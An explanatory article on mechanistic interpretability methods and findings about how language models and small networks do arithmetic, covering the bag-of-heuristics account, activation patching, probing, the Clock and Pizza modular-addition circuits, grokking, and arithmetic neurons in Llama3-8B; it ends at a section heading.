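# Bags of heuristics in language models: what mechanistic analyses find behind correct answers

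## What a correct answer leaves open, and how researchers look inside a model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or symbol that could come next. One explanation for how such a model gets some answers right is that it uses a "bag of heuristics", a collection of many simple rules that each respond to one pattern in the input and favour some answers over others. No single rule solves the problem, but the rules' contributions add up, in no fixed order, and the right answer usually ends with the highest total.

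Most of the evidence concerns arithmetic, which suits the question because a network could do it in several quite different ways. The evidence comes from mechanistic analysis, in which researchers explain a model's output in terms of its internal parts, then test the explanation by changing those parts.

### Three ways to reach 158

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "226 - 68 =" as its running example. A model that correctly answers 158 could have memorised the answer, followed an algorithm or used heuristics.

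Memorisation means recalling a stored answer. The training text may have contained this exact subtraction, and the model may hold a separate entry for it, as a printed table would. Such a table could be small relative to the model. Nikankin and colleagues use numbers from 0 to 300, and only 45,451 subtractions in that range have a result of zero or more. Llama3-8B, the model they study most closely, has about eight billion adjustable parameters.

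An algorithm is one connected procedure that gives the right answer for every input in its domain. The school method of subtraction is an example. To compute 226 − 68, one starts with the units column, where 6 is smaller than 8, so one borrows a ten and writes 8. In the tens column, 1 is now smaller than 6, so one borrows again and writes 5. The hundreds column keeps its remaining 1, which gives 158. The order matters because the tens column depends on whether one borrowed in the units column.

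A heuristic is a simple rule that responds to one pattern and does not solve the task alone. For example, a model could answer 226 − 68 with two rules. One responds when the first number is near 225 and the second is near 68, and gives a point to every answer from 150 to 165. The other responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 8, and gives a point to every answer that ends in 8. Only 158 gets both points. Neither rule subtracts, and they can act in either order. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models they examined work mainly in this way, with far more than two rules.

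The three methods could give identical answers on every problem up to 300, but they work differently on "1226 - 68 =". The table has no entry for it, and the school method needs one more column. The final-digit rule still favours numbers that end in 8, but the range rule no longer applies, so this two-rule bag can't single out 1158.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), states that two models with the same inputs and outputs may perform radically different computations, and one may rely on brittle shortcuts. *You Are What You Eat*, a position paper by Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), argues from the same premise that standard testing cannot give sufficient assurance of safety. The premise has experimental support. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes a large set of classifiers trained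 on an artificial task. All of them scored perfectly on held-out examples of the kind they were trained on, but they followed different rules on examples of another kind.

Inputs like the ones used to train or study a model are called in-distribution, and inputs that differ from them systematically are called out-of-distribution. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) created out-of-distribution inputs in two ways. They either changed something irrelevant to the task, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign in a question about whether a price lies between two limits, or changed the input values themselves, such as giving people names from another language. The correct procedure stayed the same in both cases, but the models' accuracy fell.

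In arithmetic, the usual shift is to longer numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a small Llama model, given extra training on arithmetic, whose accuracy collapsed on additions with more digits. The paper also notes that longer numbers test two abilities at once, representing the numeral and applying the procedure to it. Such a collapse is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks an algorithm than it first appears.

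### The parts of a transformer

These models are transformers, networks that repeat a few kinds of component in layers. A transformer first splits its input into units of text called tokens. In Llama3-8B every number up to 1,000 is a single token, so "226 - 68 =" has four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. The answer, 158, is also one token, so the model has to produce it in one step. The model never receives the digits 2, 2 and 6 separately, so any column-by-column method would first have to recover them. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models which split numbers into single digits might work differently.

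Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, at its own position in the sequence. The vector at a position then serves as a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Every component takes the current sum as its input and adds its own output:

final vector = starting vector + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

Attention moves information between positions. The model predicts the answer at the equals sign, where the starting vector holds nothing about 226 or 68, so attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) have to bring that information across. The MLP, or feed-forward layer, works on one position at a time. It consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron has an activation, a number that depends on the input, and a fixed vector that it writes in proportion to that activation. Leaving out a constant term, the layer's output is a plain sum:

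MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here a is a neuron's activation and v its fixed vector.

The model converts the final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, and turns the logits into probabilities. The token with the highest logit is the most probable answer. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can estimate what a single neuron contributes to a single logit. They convert the neuron's fixed vector into token scores as if it were the final vector, a technique known as the logit lens. If a neuron's vector gives the token 158 a score of 0.3 and the neuron's activation is 2, the neuron adds about 0.6 to that token's logit. The figure is approximate because the model also rescales the sum. The architecture therefore doesn't require any one part to compute 226 − 68, since a few hundred small additions to the logit of 158 would be enough to produce the right answer.

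### Changing a part and watching the answer

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with the one from another input. Nikankin and colleagues pair "226 - 68 =" with a prompt such as "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. They run the second prompt and save its activations. Then they run the first prompt, overwrite the output of one component with the saved version, and let the rest of the computation proceed. If 158 becomes less probable, or 38 more so, that component matters. Their measure averages the two relative changes, where P is a probability before the patch and P* the probability after it:

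effect = ½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

If the patch raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.02 and cuts that of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6, the two terms are 1 and 0.5, and the effect is their average, 0.75. Repeating this for each component at each position, over many pairs of prompts, shows which components affect the answer and at which positions.

The map depends on the choice of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching traces only the difference between the two inputs. The pair above differs in both numbers and the operation. Patching with a pair such as "226 - 68 =" and "226 - 61 =" would find the components that handle the second number but not those that handle the minus sign.

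What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Putting activations from the other prompt into the run on "226 - 68 =" tests whether a component is necessary. Putting activations from "226 - 68 =" into the other run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore 158. The necessity test misses two components that can each produce the answer alone, because when one is patched the other still produces it. If the answer requires both components, the sufficiency test misses them. Heimersheim and Nanda insist that patching results support claims only about the kind of prompts used.

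Ablation is cruder and needs only one prompt. The experimenter sets a component's activation to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and measures how much worse the model performs. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Using the average over arithmetic prompts also removes what is specific to 226 and 68 while keeping what all such prompts share. A drop in accuracy shows that the model was using the component, but not what it was using it for. Zeroing a neuron could disrupt the subtraction itself, or only whatever makes the model output a number next.

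Both techniques help to identify a circuit, the subset of a model's components that does most of the work on one task. Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's performance the circuit keeps when the experimenter ablates everything else. Nikankin and colleagues take the logit of the correct answer, divide it by the highest logit of any token, and call the result NL. Then:

faithfulness = (NL of circuit − NL with everything ablated) / (NL of full model − NL with everything ablated)

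For a correctly answered prompt, the full model's NL is 1. If NL is 0.40 with everything ablated and 0.97 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.57 / 0.60, or 0.95. This doesn't mean the circuit gets 95% of subtractions right, because NL is only a proxy for accuracy. If another answer scores slightly higher than 158, the circuit's answer is wrong but NL barely changes. High faithfulness also doesn't show which of the three routes to 158 the model uses, since even a lookup table would have a faithful circuit.

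### Reading a value, and swapping it

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a quantity from a model's activations. To find where 158 first appears, Nikankin and colleagues train a separate probe for each layer and position. Each probe receives the vector at that layer and position and chooses among the 1,000 possible answers. They fit the probes on 80% of the problems that the model answered correctly and test them on the other 20%. If the probes at the equals sign succeed only from a certain layer onwards, this indicates that the answer becomes readable at that layer.

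A probe can detect information that the model does not use because, as Barez and colleagues note, a vector can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later component uses. For example, a probe might read from the vector for 226 that the number is even, while the rest of the model makes no use of that information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models encoded properties their task did not require, and that probes could recover a property well above chance even when it varied at random. A sufficiently flexible probe could also learn to do the model's task itself. Given a vector that holds 226 and 68 separately, it could learn to subtract them, and its success would reveal little about the model. Researchers therefore prefer simple linear probes, and treat a positive result as a reason to intervene on the activations rather than as an explanation.

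Distributed alignment search combines the two ideas. It looks for a subspace, meaning a set of directions in the activations, that carries a chosen variable, and tests it by swapping in its values from another run. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model uses the school method and stores whether the units column borrows. The units column borrows in 226 − 68 but not in 229 − 61. The researcher copies only the "borrow" subspace from the second run into the first. If the model does use the school method, the units digit should stay 8 and the tens column should no longer give up a ten, so the model should give the wrong answer 168 instead of 158. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the model's output matches the prediction.

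Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, and a toy network in their paper shows why it works with directions instead of single neurons. The network computes "p and q" from two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It has two hidden units and outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8, which gives the correct answer for every input. Suppose the network runs on (0, 1), but the first hidden unit's value is replaced with its value from a run on (1, 1). If that unit stood for p, the output should change to "true". Instead, the units hold 0.60 and 0.94, which sum to 1.54, so the output stays "false". This happens because the network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each unit holds a mixture of p and q. When the hidden values are rotated back by 20 degrees, every swap gives the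 predicted result.

In a large model nobody knows the rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search finds it by gradient descent, adjusting the directions step by step until the swaps produce the predicted answers as often as possible. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, where the rows of Q are the directions found, r(base) is the vector to be changed and r(source) the one that supplies the new value:

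new vector = (I − QᵀQ) r(base) + QᵀQ r(source)

The first term keeps everything outside the subspace, and the second fills the subspace with values from the other run. A high score is evidence that the subspace plays the causal role of the proposed variable, which a probe cannot establish. But the search only tests variables that researchers have proposed.

### Two definitions of "heuristic"

Researchers use the word "heuristic" in different senses. Nikankin and colleagues look for heuristics in the neurons of a particular model. They list the prompts that fit a pattern, such as all subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. They then take the same number of prompts from the top of a neuron's ranking, which orders prompts by how strongly they activate it. (For rules that promote answers directly, the ranking also weighs how far the neuron's vector favours the correct answer.) If the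 two lists overlap by more than 60%, they count the neuron as implementing that heuristic.

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, study the task of deciding which of two quantities is larger. They call a rule a heuristic if it disagrees with the correct rule on at least one possible input. "Choose the larger numeral" is a heuristic because it picks 110 cm over 1.2 m, whether or not any model uses it. They test separately whether a model behaves as though it used the rule, by predicting the model's preferences and by distributed alignment search. They acknowledge that their methods do not identify the model's computation uniquely or rule out that it also computes the exact answer. A bag of heuristics in their sense is therefore a weaker claim about a model's internals than one in the sense of Nikankin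 and colleagues.

Their task also shows that rules that fail separately can be exact together. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the numerals in 110 cm and 1.2 m differ by 1.96 in favour of the first quantity, and the units differ by 2 in favour of the second. The sum is −0.04, which correctly makes 1.2 m the longer. Adding the two differences with equal weight gives the correct answer for every pair of quantities. If the numeral gets 5% more weight than the unit, however, the sum becomes +0.06 and the answer for this pair is wrong, though answers for pairs that are far apart are still correct.

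## The clean case: small networks that add with sines and cosines

In the comparison of 110 cm with 1.2 m, two rules that each fail alone gave an exact answer when they had equal weight. Some small networks add numbers in a related way, by summing several wave-shaped scores, and researchers have traced their method almost completely. These networks perform modular addition, which is addition on a circle, where the count returns to 0 when it reaches a fixed number called the modulus. A clock works modulo 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Adding angles gives the same answer. Ten o'clock is 300 degrees from the top, and three hours add 90. The total, 390 degrees, is one full turn plus 30 degrees, which is the position of the 1.

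Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, showed that a small transformer had learned to add modulo 113 in this way. It has one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. Each prompt has the form "a b =", and every number from 0 to 112 is a separate token, so the input doesn't indicate which numbers are neighbours. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

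### Adding by rotation

The method starts by placing each number on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network turns a into the point with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. The numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle k times, so they go round once at frequency 1 and fourteen times at frequency 14.

The next step adds the two angles. The network never handles the angles themselves, only their sines and cosines, but two school identities give the result from products:

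cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Sines and cosines repeat after a full turn, so the network needs no separate step to return to 0 at 113. Attention can supply some of the products. In two of the four heads, the weight the head gives to a number is a wave in a and b, and the head multiplies this weight by the sines and cosines it copies.

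Finally, the network scores every candidate answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

Here cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants stored in the output weights, so this step is only a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo 113, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. The logit of c adds up these scores over several frequencies, each with its own weight α:

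logit(c) ≈ α₁cos(w₁(a+b−c)) + α₂cos(w₂(a+b−c)) + …

A smaller modulus shows why one frequency is not enough. Modulo 7, 5 + 4 is 2. With equal weights, frequencies 1 and 3 give these scores:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
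| Sum | 0.40 | −0.28 | 2.00 | −0.28 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores highest, but it leads the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 by only about 0.38. Those two answers score very low at frequency 3. The high-scoring wrong answers at frequency 3 are 0 and 4, which score low at frequency 1. Adding the two sets of scores increases the right answer's lead to about 1.60.

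With a modulus of 113 the problem is much worse, since at any single frequency the right answer scores less than 0.002 above the closest wrong one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so the two frequencies together rule it out. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores above 0.96 at both, and lowering its score takes a third frequency.

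### Checking the account

Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the network's weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits any pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the vectors for the numbers. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six had sizeable components, and later parts of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each of these key frequencies, explains 95% of the variance in the logits over all pairs and all candidate answers, more than 1.4 million numbers in total.

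Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the network's signal to test whether it uses these waves, since a good fit doesn't show that it does. They measured the loss, a penalty that grows as the right answer becomes less probable. The trained network's loss was 0.00000024, while giving all 113 answers equal probability would yield about 4.7. When they removed the ten directions for the sines and cosines of the five key frequencies from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than uniform guessing. When they instead removed all frequencies except these five from the logits, the loss fell by 70%. The five frequencies are therefore necessary and sufficient for the network's performance, and the rest of the signal slightly harmed it.

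They also found that for 433 of the 512 neurons, a short expression in the sines and cosines of one frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing those neurons' activations with the expressions raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

Four more networks, trained in the same way from other random starting points, used the same method with three or four key frequencies each. One of them used 2, 9, 19 and 31. Nanda and colleagues then varied the number of layers, the amount of training data and the modulus. Every network that they trained with weight decay and that generalised used some version of the method. (Weight decay is a standard training rule that continually pulls the weights towards zero.)

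### Grokking: late and sudden generalisation

Before it learned this method, the network memorised its training pairs and failed on the others. It started to answer the others correctly only much later. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) gave this pattern its name. In the paper's most extreme example, a small transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of the possible problems. It got nearly all of those right within 1,000 training steps, but took nearly a million steps to do as well on the other half. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), researchers at OpenAI found the effect by accident, after networks had trained for much longer than usual.

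From the outside, the change looks sudden. Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the final method to study what happened earlier, computing two quantities throughout training. Restricted loss measures how well the network performs when only the key frequencies remain in its logits. Excluded loss measures how well it performs on the training pairs without those frequencies. Removing the five key frequencies barely affects a network that has memorised the pairs, but greatly worsens the performance of one that relies on the trigonometric method.

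The two measures divide training into three phases. In the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorises, and the key frequencies play no part. From about epoch 1,400 to 9,400, it builds the trigonometric circuit. Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, but accuracy on new pairs barely moves. From 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removes the memorised solution, which Nanda and colleagues call cleanup. Test accuracy jumps only in this phase because, although the general method was already in place, the remains of memorisation were interfering with it.

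Weight decay helps explain why the network switches from memorisation to the trigonometric method. A memorised table needs more weight for every additional pair, while the trigonometric method needs the same weight however many pairs there are. With at least 60% of the pairs in the training set, the network generalised immediately, but with 10% or 20% it still hadn't after 40,000 epochs. Varma and colleagues developed the idea of two competing circuits into a theory. Barez and colleagues report that this theory correctly predicted a new effect called ungrokking, in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorisation. Weight decay can't be the full explanation, because Power and colleagues used none in their million-step example, although the networks of Nanda and colleagues never grokked without it or a similar pressure.

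The two measures are also limited because computing them requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. They could therefore describe the hidden progress only afterwards and could not predict when the jump would come.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether networks that learn this task always learn the same method. Using a modulus of 59, they compared a standard one-layer transformer with one in which they fixed the attention so that both numbers always had the same weight. Both reached perfect accuracy and usually placed the numbers on circles.

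Zhong and colleagues call the method that Nanda and colleagues found the Clock. It needs products, which attention can provide. With fixed attention, the network can only average the two points before they reach the MLP:

average = cos(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)]

The average is a point inside the circle. Its direction depends on half of a + b, and its distance from the centre depends on a − b. The MLP then has to double the angle, and it can do so without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting scores differ from the Clock's by one factor:

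Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The possible answers divide the inside of the circle into slices, which gives the Pizza its name. The extra factor makes some sums harder than others. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2. Using frequency 1 alone, the Clock gives the right answer a lead of 0.38 in both cases. The Pizza's lead is 0.34 for 5 + 4 but only 0.08 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 lie almost opposite each other on the circle, so their average falls near the centre.

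Researchers can distinguish the two kinds of network by checking whether the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference between the two inputs, as it does in a Pizza network but should not in a Clock network. Zhong and colleagues measure this with "distance irrelevance", which runs from 0, when the difference between the inputs accounts for all the variation in the correct logit, to 1, when it accounts for none. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85. A second test compares how the logits respond to small changes in the first and second numbers. The two responses were 99% similar in the network with fixed attention and 33% similar in the standard one.

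They then removed all but one of the circles from the Pizza network. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and its errors clustered at particular differences between a and b, as the formula predicts. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%, and with six it was 100%. Each circle fails on a predictable set of inputs, and the network is exact only because the other circles compensate.

Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with attention between fixed and fully free. As attention gained influence, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. But only about 34% of all the one-layer networks, and about 10% of those with two to four layers, arranged their numbers on clean circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those methods for later work. Training on modular addition therefore doesn't always produce the Clock, even in networks with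 perfect scores.

### How different are the two methods?

Later work has narrowed the gap between Clock and Pizza. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained networks with fixed attention and compared their complete logits with both formulas. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the Pizza formula 86%, the reverse of what one would expect. The cause was a second, weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the neuron's main frequency. This wave adds to the right answer's score exactly where the Pizza factor is close to zero, so the network largely cancels the Pizza's weakness before the output.

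Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, these inputs formed the filled disc produced by averaging two points on a circle. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were again almost indistinguishable by this measure. This is strong evidence that they share a first step, but the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured at the output still need an explanation.

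Yip and colleagues also filled a gap in the original account. Nanda and colleagues had found formulas that match what the neurons produce, but had not explained how a layer of such simple units produces it. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. Yip and colleagues showed that, together, the neurons approximate an integral, where φ is a shift that differs from neuron to neuron:

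∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

The integral runs over a full turn, and each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. In the most closely studied network, the sum of the rectangles differed from the true integral by 3% to 5%. The pattern also held in most of the 150 other networks trained to test how general it was.

Each neuron in such a network responds to a range of inputs and favours a range of answers, many of them wrong, so no single neuron computes the sum. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the neurons' combined output as a majority vote. They trained a network with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23 and found that each neuron responded to a single frequency. Among neurons with the same frequency, the phase shifts were spread almost evenly round the circle. This makes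 the neurons' individual errors cancel and leaves the signal for the correct sum. Individually, these neurons would look much like the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models.

### An approximate Chinese remainder method

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that Clock and Pizza are two ways to carry out a single, more general method. Its outline comes from the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 fits both. This works because 91 is 7 × 13. The moduli 59 and 113 are prime, so they can't be split this way.

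McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use approximate cosets, which also work for primes. For example, with modulus 113 and frequency 14, a step of 8 brings the wave almost back to where it was, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of 113. A neuron with this frequency therefore responds almost equally to numbers that are 8 apart, as if it were sorting them by their remainder when divided by 8. Such numbers form an approximate coset. Frequency 35 groups numbers that are 42 apart. Each group contains many wrong answers, but only the right one ranks high in all of them.

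The theory predicts that if a network's frequencies are random, a number proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough for the right answer to score well above the others. McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in MLP networks and transformers over a wide range of moduli, and the counts closely followed a logarithmic curve. They also trained networks with modulus 66, a composite number, and these tended to learn frequencies that yield exact remainders, as expected if the approximate groups stand in for exact ones.

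The unification holds at a fairly abstract level. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that two programmers write with different data structures. The plan is the same, but the compiled code may have little in common. Whether Clock and Pizza count as one algorithm or two depends on how detailed the description is, which is a problem for mechanistic explanations in general. MLP networks with a single hidden layer and fixed input vectors learn every possible frequency, and the number of these is about half the modulus. Adding a layer or training the input vectors cuts this number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

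### Why this became the standard, and what it leaves out

An explainer by Google's PAIR research team calls modular addition "essentially the fruit fly of grokking". The task has had much the same role in mechanistic analysis more broadly, because few explanations of a trained network pass as many tests as the one for modular addition. That explanation consists of equations, so researchers can check it number by number, or replace parts of the network with the equations and see whether the network still works. They can also retrain the network from another starting point and find the same structure. The explanation also accounts for grokking, which it was not built to fit.

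The method also works for modular multiplication, where earlier work had found all frequencies at once and no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) attributes this to the order in which researchers had listed the numbers. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. For example, 3 × 6 is 3¹ × 3³, or 3⁴, which is 4 modulo 7. Once the numbers are listed by exponent, multiplication becomes addition and the few key frequencies reappear.

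These tests depend on conditions that don't hold for a language model. The network performs one task and has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can run them all and establish that the procedure is right for its entire domain, which makes it an algorithm in the strict sense. But because none of those inputs contains a longer number or an unfamiliar format, researchers can't use this setting to test how the method would perform out-of-distribution. The network's published dimensions also imply roughly 230,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about eight billion in Llama3-8B. Nanda and colleagues note that even at this size the analysis took a great deal of manual work.

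Training on a single task may also affect what the network learns. However, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that such tricks are not limited to networks trained on a single task, citing evidence that a pretrained language model uses similar periodic representations.

The arithmetic also differs, because sums modulo 113 wrap round and ordinary sums do not. Sines and cosines wrap round too, so they suit modular addition unusually well. For 226 − 68, a wave that repeats every 10 can favour numbers ending in 8, but it gives 158 and 168 the same score, so a language model needs something else to tell them apart.

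## How pretrained models combine simple neurons into arithmetic answers

A wave that repeats every 10 numbers has the same value at 158 and 168, but neurons in Llama3-8B respond to other patterns too. Nikankin and colleagues found one neuron that is highly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and others that respond to results divisible by 8 or to two equal inputs. They argue that the model reaches its answer by adding up the contributions of many such neurons.

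They studied four models: Llama3-8B and the larger Llama3-70B, both from Meta, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. All four are pretrained models, which means that they had learned arithmetic only as a by-product of predicting general text. Their accuracy on numbers from 0 to 300 differs enormously:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
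| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The division scores of the two older models overstate their ability, because only the whole-number part of the answer counts, and that part is 0 in half of the problems. To find the mechanism, Nikankin and colleagues used only problems that a model answered correctly, so their account of subtraction in Pythia is based on the 4% of subtraction problems it got right.

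### The route from the inputs to the answer

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, had already traced how information about numbers moves through such models. They gave GPT-J questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" and patched whole attention and MLP layers. They scored each patch by averaging the relative changes in the two answers' probabilities, a measure they introduced and Nikankin and colleagues later adopted. Patching the first MLP layer had a strong effect at the positions of the two numbers. At the last token, the strong effects came from attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20.

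To distinguish layers that carry the inputs from layers that carry the result, Stolfo and colleagues paired questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. With these pairs, patching a layer that carries the inputs should still disturb the output, but patching a layer that carries only the result should change very little. The later MLPs at the last token accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all MLPs, measured on a logarithmic scale, when the answers differed, but only 4.4% when the answers were the same. The effect of attention hardly changed. Attention therefore brings the inputs to the end of the prompt, and the later MLPs turn them into information about the result.

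Those MLPs do more than make the model output a number. Their share was 8.7% when GPT-J only had to retrieve a number from the prompt ("How many apples does Paul have?").

Nikankin and colleagues found the same route with four-token prompts such as "226 - 68 =". They used 100 problems per operation to find the circuit and another 100 to evaluate it. In Llama3-8B, only six of the 1,024 attention heads are needed for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needs 20. Three heads take part in all four operations. One copies the first number to the equals sign, another copies the second number, and the third copies the operator. Blocking all earlier attention into the positions they copy from did not change the circuit's performance, so the head that copies 68 carries no information about 226.

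Attention copies more than the bare token, because the first MLP layer has already added information about the number. Some neurons in that layer respond to numbers above 100, some to numbers that end in 8, and one to numbers near 17 or 170. In the running example, 226 should activate the neurons for numbers above 100, and 68 should activate those for numbers that end in 8. Attention may also be selective. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) splits the attention of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B into smaller units, and reports that each arithmetic unit uses several unrelated heuristics to fetch certain inputs.

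The circuit's faithfulness in Llama3-8B averaged 0.96 across the four operations. With the smallest workable set of heads for each operation, faithfulness ranged from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. Probes could recover the correct answer only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onwards, halfway through the model. Nikankin and colleagues searched those layers at the equals sign for the neurons that produce the answer.

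### Neurons as keys and values

The researchers patched each neuron in the later layers separately and ranked the neurons by their effect. The circuit kept its high faithfulness when they left only the top 200 or so neurons per layer (1.5%) unchanged and set all others in the later layers to their average activation. Over 16 layers, that makes about 3,200 neurons for each operation. The sets for different operations overlap only partly. On average, two sets share 54% of their combined neurons.

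To interpret these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues used an idea that Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021. Each neuron has two fixed vectors, a key and a value. The key determines which pattern the neuron detects, and the better the vector at the equals sign matches the key, the more strongly the neuron activates. The neuron then writes the value, which promotes certain tokens.

The results that activate a neuron can closely match the numbers it promotes. One neuron in layer 31 is active for additions with a result between about 240 and 270, and the ten numbers its value vector promotes most are those from 250 to 259. A multiplication neuron in layer 30 responds to multiples of 13, and its top ten numbers, which include 585, 936 and 546, are all multiples of 13. Nikankin and colleagues call such rules direct heuristics because the neuron itself promotes plausible answers.

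Other neurons respond to only one of the inputs. For example, a neuron in layer 16 is active when the first number in an addition is small. A small first number does little to narrow down the sum, and the numbers the neuron promotes most, such as 922, 169 and 322, have no obvious connection to small first numbers. Nikankin and colleagues call this an indirect heuristic. They think the neuron's output often encodes information for later layers instead of an answer.

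They grouped the patterns into five types by looking at the activations of many neurons:

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An input or the result lies within certain limits | Results from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | An input or the result leaves a certain remainder | Results divisible by 8 |
| Pattern | The digits of an input or the result fit a template | Results with 5 as the tens digit |
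| Identical operands | The two inputs are equal | 226 − 226, where the neuron promotes 0 |
| Multi-result | The result of a division belongs to a small set | Results 1, 2, 7 and 8 |

Nikankin and colleagues describe the heuristics as an unordered combination. That fits the direct heuristics, whose contributions to a logit add up, but if indirect heuristics prepare information for later layers, they have to act first. For each operation, the paper shows four randomly chosen neurons with their labels, sixteen in all. The five whose labels concern only the inputs are all in layers 16 and 17, and ten of the eleven with a label for the result are in layer 21 or later. This small sample suggests that the heuristics act in at least two stages.

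It is also unclear how a neuron responds to a result before the model has produced one. Detecting a rough range is easy to explain, since a weighted sum of the sizes of 226 and 68 could approximate their difference. Detecting that a result is divisible by 8 takes more precise information. A periodic code like that of the small networks could provide it, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that 28 addition neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B group by Fourier frequency.

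### Matching thousands of neurons to rules

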